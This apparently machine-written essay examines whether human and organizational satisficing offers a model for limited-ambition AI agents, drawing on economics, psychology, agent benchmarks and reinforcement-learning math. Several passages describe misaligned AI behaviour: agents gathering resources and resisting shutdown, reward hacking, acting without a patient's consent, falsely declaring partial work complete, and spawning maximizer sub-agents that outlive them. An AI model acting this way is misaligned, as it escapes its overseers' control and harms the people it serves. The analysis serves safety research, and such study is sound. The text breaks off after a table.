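# What Human and Organizational Satisficing Implies for Limited-Ambition AI

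## Satisficing in people and firms, and what a limited-ambition AI would be

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Someone selling a house may take the first offer above a price they set beforehand. A firm that has reached its profit target for the year may leave its prices and methods as they are. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to the standard economic assumption that people and firms maximize, which means choosing the option with the highest expected value on some measure, such as profit.

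Some AI safety researchers want limited-ambition AI, meaning agents that pursue bounded goals and do not seek more resources or influence once they have met them. The example of people and firms seems encouraging, since they are capable and yet often stop at "good enough". How encouraging it is depends on why they stop, because a cause that lies in human biology, or in how shareholders judge a company, may have no counterpart in a trained AI agent.

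### Simon's rule and the behavioral theory of the firm

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon observed that the economists' rational chooser must know the options, foresee the possible outcomes of each, rank all the outcomes on one consistent scale and, where the outcome is uncertain, put a probability on every possibility. He found no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity, and he suggested a cruder procedure. Let V(s) be the value of an outcome s. Simon replaced the economists' V, which can take any number, with one that has only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level (or target), the level of performance that a decision-maker counts as satisfactory. The person considers the options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes all have the value 1.

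In one of Simon's examples, a homeowner selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. This two-valued scale cannot express a sensible owner's preference for $25,000 over $16,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one after another, so the owner must accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 will come. He also argued that where extra money brings less and less extra satisfaction, a single step from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 1 (satisfactory) can be a fair approximation to the owner's real scale.

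The owner's target can also change, rising when satisfactory offers come easily and falling when they don't, until an offer meets it. Simon noted that a chooser who finds no satisfactory offer may instead keep the target and widen the search. He expected more persistent decision-makers to tend to do this, so a machine that does not tire may do it too.

In an appendix, Simon worked out what a fully informed owner would do, and the answer is again a threshold. The owner's best acceptance price for each day equals the expected proceeds from not selling that day and choosing well on every later day, so the owner works backwards from the last day. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that any amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and that the owner must sell by the third day. On day three the owner takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on day two the owner should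 accept anything above $15,000. Half of day two's offers exceed that amount, averaging $17,500, and the other half lead to day three and its average of $15,000. The expected proceeds at the start of day two are therefore $16,250, which is the right acceptance price for day one. This owner maximizes by using a target, but setting it requires almost complete knowledge of the distribution of offers on all the days ahead. An owner without that knowledge, content with what Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality", starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts roughly.

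*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, traces the word to Simon's 1956 follow-up to his 1955 article. The follow-up describes an organism with very little capacity for thought that can still keep itself alive by a satisficing rule, provided the rule suits its surroundings. The 1955 article starts from the limits of the chooser, and the 1956 article adds that those limits can do little harm in a suitable environment.

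In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) defined satisficing as a way of ending a search, in which the decision-maker forms an aspiration about how good an option to find and stops at the first one that reaches it. He traced his doubts about maximizing to the mid-1930s, when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two agencies kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have compared what the last dollar achieved in each use. They could not, because nobody could measure it and because one manager saw a playground as a green space while the other saw it as a place where adults helped children to play. The causes Simon gave for satisficing are difficulties like these, rather than a preference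 for having less. People have to search for their options, they cannot work out the consequences, and their goals lack a common scale.

Two of Simon's colleagues, Richard Cyert and James March, built a theory of companies on the same foundation in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Their firm judges its results against targets based on its own past results (historical aspirations) and those of comparable firms (social aspirations). When performance falls below the target, the firm starts looking for new solutions, which is called problemistic search. As Artinger and colleagues describe this tradition, managers look first close to the existing way of working and then further afield, and if they still find nothing satisfactory, they lower the target. When performance exceeds the target, the firm accumulates slack, meaning resources beyond what its current operations need, such as spare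 staff, generous budgets or idle cash. Slack cushions a later bad year and lets departments with conflicting wishes coexist. A run of good years also raises what the firm counts as satisfactory, so its ambitions are not permanently modest.

### When satisficing is a mistake and when it works

Artinger and colleagues argue that whether a satisficer does worse than a maximizer depends on what the decision-maker can know. They use "risk" for situations where the decision-maker knows every option, possible outcome and probability, as in a lottery with published odds, and "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can list all the outcomes beforehand. They treat problems that are well defined but too large to solve much like uncertain ones. Chess, with about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, is one such problem. In a rough trial in 1955, Simon cut some 10<sup>24</sup> possible continuations of a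 chess position to fewer than 100 by looking only for a clearly winning line.

Under risk, a chooser can calculate the best option, so settling for an acceptable one usually yields less. The exceptions are searches that take time or money, or in which rejected options can't be revisited, because the optimal rule for these includes a target for when to stop. In the "secretary problem", an employer who wants the single best candidate sees candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. If the employer can only rank the candidates seen so far, the best strategy is to reject about the first 37 percent and then hire the first who is better than all of those.

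Under uncertainty, simple threshold rules often match or beat elaborate methods. The survey draws on a study of used-car dealers, nearly all of whom start with a high price, hold it for a fixed period and then cut it, usually by a predetermined margin, until the car sells. Dealers hold the price for less time in denser areas with more rivals, which suggests that they have fitted the rule to their market. Marketing managers use a simpler threshold. They assume that customers whose last purchase was less than a certain number of days ago will buy again, and that the rest will not. Across 60 datasets, predicting from the time since the last event outperformed logistic regression and random forests, standard statistical methods that used more information.

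The explanation that Artinger and colleagues offer is statistical. One can split the error of a prediction into parts:

error = bias² + variance + ε

Bias is a method's average error over many samples of data. Variance is how much its predictions vary from one sample to the next, and ε is noise that no method can remove. A method with many adjustable parameters tends to have low bias and high variance, because it also fits chance patterns in the sample. A simple rule with few parameters tends to have high bias and low variance. When the decision-maker knows the odds, there is nothing to estimate, so there is no variance and only the simple rule's bias remains. When data are scarce, variance can be the larger problem, and in that case the simple rule predicts better.

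This defence of satisficing weakens as data accumulate. In a comparison on 63 datasets that the survey cites, the advantage of simple rules vanished as the samples grew. For a portfolio of 25 stocks, however, an optimizing method needed about 250 years of data to beat an equal split of the money. Equal splitting involves no target or search, but it benefits from the same effect. Still, an AI system that learns from far more data than any car dealer has one less reason to rely on crude rules, except where the world changes so fast that old data are no guide.

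The evidence also covers less than the word "satisficing" suggests. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tested these rules on inference problems, such as predicting whether a customer will return, not on choices that express what someone wants. A cutoff that helps a manager predict correctly does not limit how much profit the manager wants.

### How developers make an AI agent, and why some want it to stop

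Many of today's AI agents are built on a language model, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts well how a text continues. People wrote most of the text, so the model picks up how people argue, bargain, plan and settle for things. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts many tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a scoring system grades each attempt, for instance by running tests on the repaired program. The score may rise with every improvement, or it may be a threshold reward, which gives a fixed amount for reaching a standard and nothing otherwise. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The learned rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions is called its policy. In deployment,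 a company connects the agent to tools such as a web browser or a payment account, gives it an instruction, and limits the time, computation or money it can use.

An agent told to earn as much as possible from an online shop would benefit from more capital and computing power, as would an agent with almost any open-ended goal, and being switched off would end its earnings. The fear is that a capable enough maximizer would gather resources and resist interruption although nobody had asked it to do either. A related fear is that the agent would raise earnings in ways the shop's owner does not want, such as inventing customer reviews. Earnings are only an imperfect measure of what the owner wants, and optimizing hard for an imperfect measure tends to produce such results. In training, this problem is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend,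 such as passing tests without solving the task.

Limited ambition is appealing because an agent told to earn $2,000 this month, and whose job really is over at that point, would have less to gain from acquiring extra capital or inventing reviews. However, the definition barely constrains how the agent reaches its target. An agent could cheat to earn the $2,000 and then do nothing more.

### A stopping rule, a capped goal and moderate-looking behaviour

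The word "satisficing" covers at least three different things, which the shop can illustrate. A stopping rule ends a search, as when the agent takes the first supplier that charges less than $5 an item. A capped goal puts a ceiling on what counts as success, so profit beyond $2,000 adds nothing. Moderate-looking behaviour is anything that leads an observer to call the agent restrained, such as the shop staying small.

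A stopping rule can serve a goal with no upper limit. The fully informed owner in Simon's appendix wants as much money as possible for the house and uses an acceptance price to get it. The shop agent might settle for an adequate supplier to save time for opening ten more shops. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon came to think "best so far" described satisficing better than "good enough". "Best so far" fits a searcher who would always like more.

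Nor does a capped goal guarantee that effort stops. The survey discusses a model from 1968, by Karl Borch, of a decision-maker who wants only to avoid bankruptcy and therefore makes its probability as small as possible. In mathematical terms this is the same as maximizing Simon's two-valued scale, because the expected value of something that is 1 on success and 0 on failure is just the probability of success:

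E[V] = P(result ≥ target)

If the shop has a 99 percent chance of making its $2,000, then on this scale another line of credit that raises the chance to 99.9 percent is still worth taking. The ceiling limits how much profit counts, but not how many resources the agent gathers to be sure of making it. In Simon's theory, restraint came from both the two-valued scale and the habit of taking the first adequate plan, so a designer who copies only the scale may not get the restraint.

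Moderate-looking behaviour is the weakest evidence of the three because many different causes can produce it. Simon made the same point in economics. Economists had cited downward-sloping demand curves, which show that people generally buy less of a thing when its price goes up, as support for the theory that consumers maximize. Drawing on the economist Gary Becker, Simon replied that a wide range of decision rules, including irrational ones, lead to the same curve, because a change in price alters what people can afford. Similarly, if an agent's shop stays small, the agent may have a capped goal, but it may also have run out of budget or lack the skill to expand.

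Telling such cases apart requires observing how the decision is made. In a 2011 experiment that the survey describes, Caplin, Dean and Martin had people indicate their preferred option at every moment of a search. They found that participants moved to better options and stopped once one exceeded their aspiration level. This is good evidence that participants used a stopping rule, but not that their goal was capped, since they might have welcomed a better option that took no extra effort to find. One could test an AI agent for a capped goal by offering it more money, time and access after it had met its target, and recording whether it used them.

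### Three routes from people to machines

A finding about people or firms can hold for an AI agent because both face the same decision problem. For example, an agent selling a house for its owner receives offers one at a time and may be unable to call back a buyer it has refused. A person selling a house faces the same constraints, so setting an acceptance price is the right method for both.

An AI could also pick up human satisficing habits by imitating human text. Sellers' guides and online forums often advise starting high and lowering the price every few weeks. A language model trained on such text may propose the same schedule when someone asks it to price a car, even in a market where it could compute something better. Transfer by this route is less reliable, because later training on scored tasks can strengthen or weaken the habit.

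Designers can also deliberately build the human pattern into an AI. A developer could write a program that lets the shop agent act until the account shows $2,000 and then withdraws the agent's access to the shop. Some researchers have proposed AI designs that use aspiration levels instead of maximization. Human behaviour is a source of ideas for such designs, but whether they work depends on the designs themselves, and people's ability to stop is not evidence either way.

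Some causes of satisficing are found only in humans, and none of the routes of transfer applies to them. Artinger and colleagues studied when taxi drivers end their shifts and found that most drivers' behaviour fits a simple rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income. They suggest that drivers choose the level to strike a reasonable balance between income and leisure. A program that runs a fleet of driverless taxis has no need for leisure. Unless it has picked up the drivers' habits from text, or a designer has given it a stopping time, the drivers' behaviour is no reason to expect the program to stop.

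## Why people stop searching, and whether AI agents have the same reasons

Taxi drivers stop working partly because they want leisure. People also stop searching because another look takes time or money, because their attention is limited, and because they get tired. AI agents face some of these limits in a different form, but their developers set many of those limits and can change them.

### What one more look costs

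Suppose that someone is choosing an apartment, that the value of each apartment is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each viewing costs an amount c on the same scale. If the best apartment so far has the value z, the next one beats it with probability 1 − z, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − z)/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more viewing. The searcher should stop at the value where that gain equals the cost:

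(1 − z)² / 2 = c, so z = 1 − √(2c)

Economists call z the reservation value. It stays the same for the apartment hunter, who has no deadline, whereas the lowest price Simon's homeowner should accept fell as the deadline approached.

If a viewing costs 0.02, the standard z is 0.8. One apartment in five meets it, so the search takes about 5 viewings on average. If the cost falls to 0.0002, the standard rises to 0.98 and the search takes about 50 viewings. In both cases the searcher wants as much value as possible, net of costs, so the search is longer only because viewings cost less.

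The example understates the effect because no apartment can be worth more than 1. Suppose instead that values have no upper limit and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most are modest and a few are very large. The expected gain from another draw is then e^(−z), and the reservation value is ln(1/c). The same fall in cost raises the reservation value from about 3.9 to about 8.5, and the average number of draws from 50 to 5,000.

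Searchers who stop because each draw takes time or money will search more when draws take less of either. For an agent that runs an online shop, a draw might be an enquiry to a supplier. A shopkeeper who needs twenty minutes for each enquiry will send a handful. An agent following the same rule might send thousands, because it can write each one for a fraction of a cent and its costs don't include the time suppliers spend answering.

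Developers also partly decide how much an agent uses up by searching. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers often limit how many an agent may use. Under the instructions in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), every token of reasoning and code counts against an agent's budget, but reading the task description does not. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains agents that look things up, and each search uses one unit of their budget. Early in training, the agent sees how many searches it has left and must consider whether the next one is worthwhile. Later, it sees only the total budget.

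A length penalty works more like the viewing cost c. It deducts a little from the training score for every token, so training favours policies that stop once further work would add less to the expected score than the penalty would subtract. This is the reservation rule with c set by the developer, who can lower it to get longer searches.

### Attention and fatigue in people

In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied Simon's idea of satisficing to survey respondents. To answer carefully, a respondent has to interpret the question, search memory, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. Krosnick argued that people cut this work short when the question is hard, when they have little practice at such thinking or when they do not much care. They may pick the first plausible option, agree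 with whatever the question asserts, or give every item in a list the same rating.

Galesic and Bosnjak tested part of this in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey* (2009). They randomized the order of the question blocks in a web questionnaire, so a given question came early for some people and late for others. When questions came late, people answered faster, wrote shorter replies to open questions and varied their ratings less. The random order rules out duller questions as the cause, but the results don't show whether respondents could no longer concentrate or no longer wanted to.

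Attention also declines when there is nothing to decide. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report its rare double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. In related experiments, Mackworth found that telling people whether they had caught each one largely prevented the decline, so part of the problem seems to have been motivation.

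The evidence on fatigue is weaker than its reputation. In *Ego Depletion* (1998), Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues found that students who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up on unsolvable puzzles after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had eaten the chocolate. They concluded that self-control draws on a limited resource. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people with a different pair of tasks and found an effect close to zero. A 36-laboratory project by Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) also found almost no effect.

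These projects tested the effect of a few minutes' effort, and a whole day's work may have a different effect. In *A Neuro-Metabolic Account of Why Daylong Cognitive Work Alters the Control of Economic Decisions* (2022), Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues had people do either hard or easy versions of the same tasks for more than six hours. By the end, those who did the hard versions were more likely to choose rewards that came soon and took little effort. The study had only about 40 participants, so it is suggestive at best.

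Bodily fatigue has no direct counterpart in a language model. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during deployment, so its thousandth job starts from the same state as its first. A model could still have picked up the habits of tired or distracted people from their writing, but one experiment suggests that training on human text does not automatically make a model as inconsistent as people are. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) set minimum prices in 60 rounds of auctions. The standard deviation of the prices was about 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models. The experiment did not measure when people or models stop searching.

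### Agents that wrap up as their context fills

An agent does accumulate text as it works. Its instructions, its own reasoning and the results from its tools all go into its context, the text that the model processes at each step. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes two limits. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take in, and the effective context window is the often much smaller number at which its reasoning becomes unacceptably poor. The second limit resembles limited human attention, since a model may handle a fact worse when a lot of other text surrounds it.

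Some agents stop before they reach either limit. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up long programming jobs as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Developers call this "context anxiety", although the term describes behaviour and need not imply a feeling. Summarizing the earlier part of the job so the same agent could continue with a shorter history did not stop this, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the context completely and had a new agent continue from a written handover.

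This cause of stopping was short-lived. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, when the engineers ran the same setup with Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months after Sonnet 4.5, the early wrapping up was "gone" and the resets no longer served a purpose. The company's other account says, a little more cautiously, that the new model "largely removed" the behaviour.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied the same pattern under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for twelve disks. All the solutions fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of other language models then checked each model's reasoning for statements that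 the task was too long for it.

| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up citing its limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

When models made such statements, they overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24 percent, and otherwise they underestimated by about 19 percent. Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that overestimating leads models to quit. That is plausible, but they asked for each estimate only after the model had finished, so a model may also have adjusted its estimate to fit what it had just done.

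They also showed that training can reduce the behaviour. They took GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, and trained it further on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length. These examples used only even numbers of disks. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of such complaints then fell from 63 to 34 percent. The model's accuracy on them rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, however, so giving up had mostly been hiding puzzles that the model could not solve anyway. (Work on an internal "desperate" signal in a model that is running out of tokens belongs with reactions to missed targets, which a later section covers.)

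### Agents that stop with plenty left

A full context cannot explain every early stop. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how much of its ability a model puts into a task. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if the result is poor, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. The researchers tested the model's abilities separately and simulated what a model that used them fully would achieve.

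In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 percent. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 readings reduces the standard deviation from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and remarked that it should probably measure them again, but it went ahead without doing so and built a worse pair of towers than it could have.

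Everitt and colleagues checked whether longer contexts were the cause by leading Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better that way, so context length was not the main explanation. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The researchers also raise the possibility that developers had trained the models to keep their output short. If so, the models were acting as if each reading counted against them, although the task didn't penalize readings.

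These results are from March and April 2025. The two models that were new then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came closest to using their abilities fully, but they are now more than a year and a half old. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two models that were already old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies.

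*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested such reasoning models on a purchasing task. An agent has 100 attempts to find the best basket of goods within a budget, without knowing how useful each product is, and only its best attempt counts. The same basket always gets the same result, so the agent learns nothing by repeating one. The agent is instructed to explore thoroughly, and trying a new basket uses one attempt, just as repeating an old one does. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested by March 2025, proposed a new basket in only about 27 to 46 percent of its attempts, depending on the difficulty. Telling it how many attempts it had and that only the best would count did not consistently help.

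Newer models explored more, so the narrow search of the early models was not a lasting feature of language models. On the medium and hard versions, o3-mini, tested in early 2025, proposed fewer distinct baskets than o4-mini, tested that April. In turn, o4-mini proposed fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Fish and colleagues tested between September and December 2025. They found no clear relationship between exploration and score, so they regard the increase as a change in tendency rather than skill.

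The clearest AI counterpart of a satisficing stop comes from web research. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult questions and different limits on the number of searches. It made about 13.8 searches on average with a limit of 30, and about 14.2 with a limit of 100. It stopped because it judged its answer sufficient or because it was stuck. The researchers then added a short guideline and a counter that showed the remaining budget after every step. With a limit of 100, accuracy rose from 12.6 to 14.6 percent, and it kept rising at larger budgets, where the ordinary agent's accuracy had levelled off. The added text weakened the model's tendency to stop without any retraining.

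Tests from 2026 show that agents still stop early, often because they misjudge their own work. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once submitted a partial file with 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave 17 models computer tasks that took about an hour and a half per run on average, and the best model passed 28.3 percent of them. Many runs ended when time ran out, and agents that chose to stop had often not checked whether the work was finished. An agent with a high standard can still stop too soon if it wrongly believes it has met that standard.

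An agent that gives up because it sees no next step will carry on once it can see one. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), agents mostly had trouble finding a way forward. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an advocate helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker. Each of 14 models could take up to 150 actions per case. The average run took 46 to 127 steps, depending on the model, and agents achieved everything required in 47 percent of runs. When two of the models were given a workable route, the share of their runs that passed every check rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent.

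Agents also fail to stop when they should. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during a box-pushing puzzle whether they could still succeed within their budget. In runs that ended in failure, models that had used 60 percent of the budget answered yes more than 70 percent of the time. Quitting too early and persisting too long both suggest that agents judge their progress poorly, not that they prefer modest results.

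### What a developer can remove

Token budgets and length penalties are the easiest limits to remove, because they are settings. The context limit is harder, since a given model cannot read past its window, but developers can work around it. Anthropic sells tools that clear old results from an agent's context and let it store notes elsewhere, so that it can continue a job that would not fit in the window. Further training, a budget counter and newer models have reduced early stopping. Everitt and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately make models more goal-directed by using a measure like theirs as a training target. Customers who pay for finished work give developers a reason to do this, as the section on competition discusses.

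An agent's search takes some money and time whatever the developer does. Computing uses electricity and chips, and a supplier may take a week to reply. When Anthropic had a single agent build a program for making video games, the game in it did not respond to the controls. A version with separate planning and checking agents produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. Few people would pay that for a trivial job, but the extra cost may hardly matter for a valuable one. Expense therefore restrains an agent least when the stakes are highest, and restrains it even less as computing gets cheaper.

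None of these limits is a sound basis for safety if it is only a by-product of how current models work. A company can instead impose a limit on purpose. If a separate program cuts off the shop agent's payment account after a fixed sum, the cap holds even if the next model searches more persistently, as long as the agent cannot get around it. But the company must choose to keep the cap, and the cap limits only payments from that account.

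An agent that makes little effort can also behave badly. Vasudevan and colleagues found at least one broken rule in 254 of the 921 runs in which agents got the patient everything required. In 164 of those 254 runs, the agent had acted without a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent. Asking for consent is an extra step, and an agent that limits its steps may skip it.

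## What training does with a "good enough" target

A developer who wants an agent to stop at "good enough" might train it with a threshold reward, which gives full reward for ten paperclips and nothing extra for an eleventh. This resembles Simon's two-valued scale, but the standard applies at a different point. A person checks each plan against the standard before acting and stops looking once a plan meets it. Training applies the standard to the result of each attempt, then makes whatever led to passing results more likely.

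### Ten paperclips

Suppose the reward is 1 for at least ten paperclips and 0 for fewer. The expected reward is then the probability of meeting the standard, as on Simon's scale. Suppose also that the agent could do the job in three ways.

| Plan | What the agent does | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| A | Makes ten paperclips and stops | 0.90 |
| B | Makes some spares and checks them all | 0.97 |
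| C | Secures extra wire, money and machine time first | 0.999 |

A person who considers a 90 percent chance good enough, and who thinks of plan A first, chooses plan A. (Simon's 1955 rule was stricter and required every possible outcome to be satisfactory.) The training objective ranks plan C first because the extra resources make the first ten paperclips more certain, just as another line of credit made the shop agent's $2,000 more certain. Here, however, the training procedure favours plan C even if the agent never compares probabilities.

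The choice of training method does not change this ranking. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that when rewards are 0 or 1, several popular methods all maximize an increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. For REINFORCE, that function is p itself, and for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train language models, it is close to 2 arcsin √p. If the model is flexible enough, all of these methods have the same best policy, which always passes.

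The function does affect how much each improvement counts. Moving from plan A to plan B raises p by 0.07, and moving from B to C raises it by about 0.03. On GRPO's scale, the gains are about 0.30 and 0.28, so the second move counts almost as much as the first.

Training can still favor another plan over plan C. It cannot reinforce a plan that the agent never tries, and a sealed training environment may have no extra wire or money to secure. The scoring system can also deduct points for extra work. If it deducts 0.02 for plan B and 0.12 for plan C, the totals are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.879, and plan B scores highest.

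Such deductions apply only to what the developer chooses to penalize. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, penalizes long answers. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows steadily to a full point at 20,480. Extra checking adds no penalty below the first limit, and a penalty on tokens does not cover the use of money or machines.

Many developers also penalize the model for drifting from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explained that a 0/1 reward gives the same score to all policies that always pass, and that the KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the one closest to the original model. For example, the reward alone doesn't distinguish an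 agent that makes ten paperclips and stops from one that makes ten and then buys the factory. If the original model rarely bought factories, the KL penalty favours the agent that stops.

The tie-break is weak, however, when pass rates differ. In a small worked example, Dymetman compared a policy that passed 93 percent of the time and otherwise stayed close to the original model with one that passed 98 percent of the time by almost always giving the same answer. With a small enough KL penalty, the second policy scores higher. *DAPO* omits the penalty altogether, on the grounds that models trained to reason at length don't need it.

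### Armstrong's argument that a satisficer may become a maximizer

Even an agent that really does have a satisficing rule might not keep it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagined an agent that is content once the expected number of paperclips reaches 9, for instance because it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. If the agent can rewrite its own program, it has an easy way to get there, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips and a satisficer sometimes does not, so

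E[paperclips, with a maximizer in charge] ≥ E[paperclips, with a satisficer in charge]

If a plan reaches the target, a maximizer will therefore do at least as well. When the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself as a maximizer, rewriting is the easier route. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have ruled out every form of this self-rewriting.

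His title claims more than this argument supports. The agent accepts anything that reaches 9, whether that is becoming a maximizer or simply making the paperclips. The argument establishes only that the agent has no reason to refuse to become a maximizer.

A reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as one. Another reader objected that Sally could instead choose a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it. Armstrong replied that this removes the need to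 rewrite, but that in many situations such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer.

An agent that can't change its own program might build a maximizer instead. The shop agent, for example, could start a second agent, tell it to earn as much as possible, and wait for the $2,000 to arrive. The second agent would keep running after the shop agent had finished. One reader thought that such leftover helpers were the real problem, rather than any tendency to become a maximizer.

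Much of the discussion under the post was about what a satisficer is. Armstrong's version has a target for the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, a gamble whose expected value is 10. Several readers preferred to cap the value of each outcome at 9 before taking the average. The gamble is then almost worthless, and an uncapped maximizer that would take such gambles would be a bad replacement for the capped agent. Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped value is already a maximizer, and that it might use enormous resources to make sure it had nine paperclips. He and one critic eventually agreed that they differed only over terminology, since his kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer and the capped kind already is one.

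Neither kind is quite Simon's satisficer, who takes the first option that is good enough. One reader noticed this and added that such an agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers its options. If it considers "make ten paperclips" before "rewrite yourself", it makes ten paperclips. Armstrong's argument therefore has to assume that the agent considers rewriting itself early. Training largely determines which options an agent built on a language model considers first, so we can't tell from the stopping rule alone whether it will rewrite itself.

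Another reader brought in search costs. On this view a satisficer values p − c, where p is now the number of paperclips and c is the cost of getting them, including the calculations. Like the apartment hunter, it stops when continuing would add more to c than to p, so it would refuse a rewrite with a high c. But it could build a maximizer by giving a second agent a one-sentence, open-ended instruction, and c for that may already be too low to matter.

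Armstrong's later paper, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), describes a satisficer that does have a reason to refuse. The agent tries to keep the expected value of its goal between two bounds. With bounds of 9 and 11 paperclips, it generally won't turn itself into a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would probably overshoot. This exception to the 2011 argument is narrow, because the agent could still become a maximizer of something else, such as a score that equals 1 when the result lands between the bounds. The bounds also apply only to the average, so a 1 percent chance of 1,000 paperclips would be acceptable. Armstrong called the design "not useful for anything directly", although it has something in common with AI designs that aim at an exact target.

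### Where training comes to rest

Training on a threshold reward does stop at some point, and GRPO shows exactly where. The method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the formula for the score of each attempt:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

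Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. Suppose 6 of 8 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each pass then scores 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.58 and each failure scores −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73.

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Score of a pass | Score of a failure | Standard deviation |
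|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

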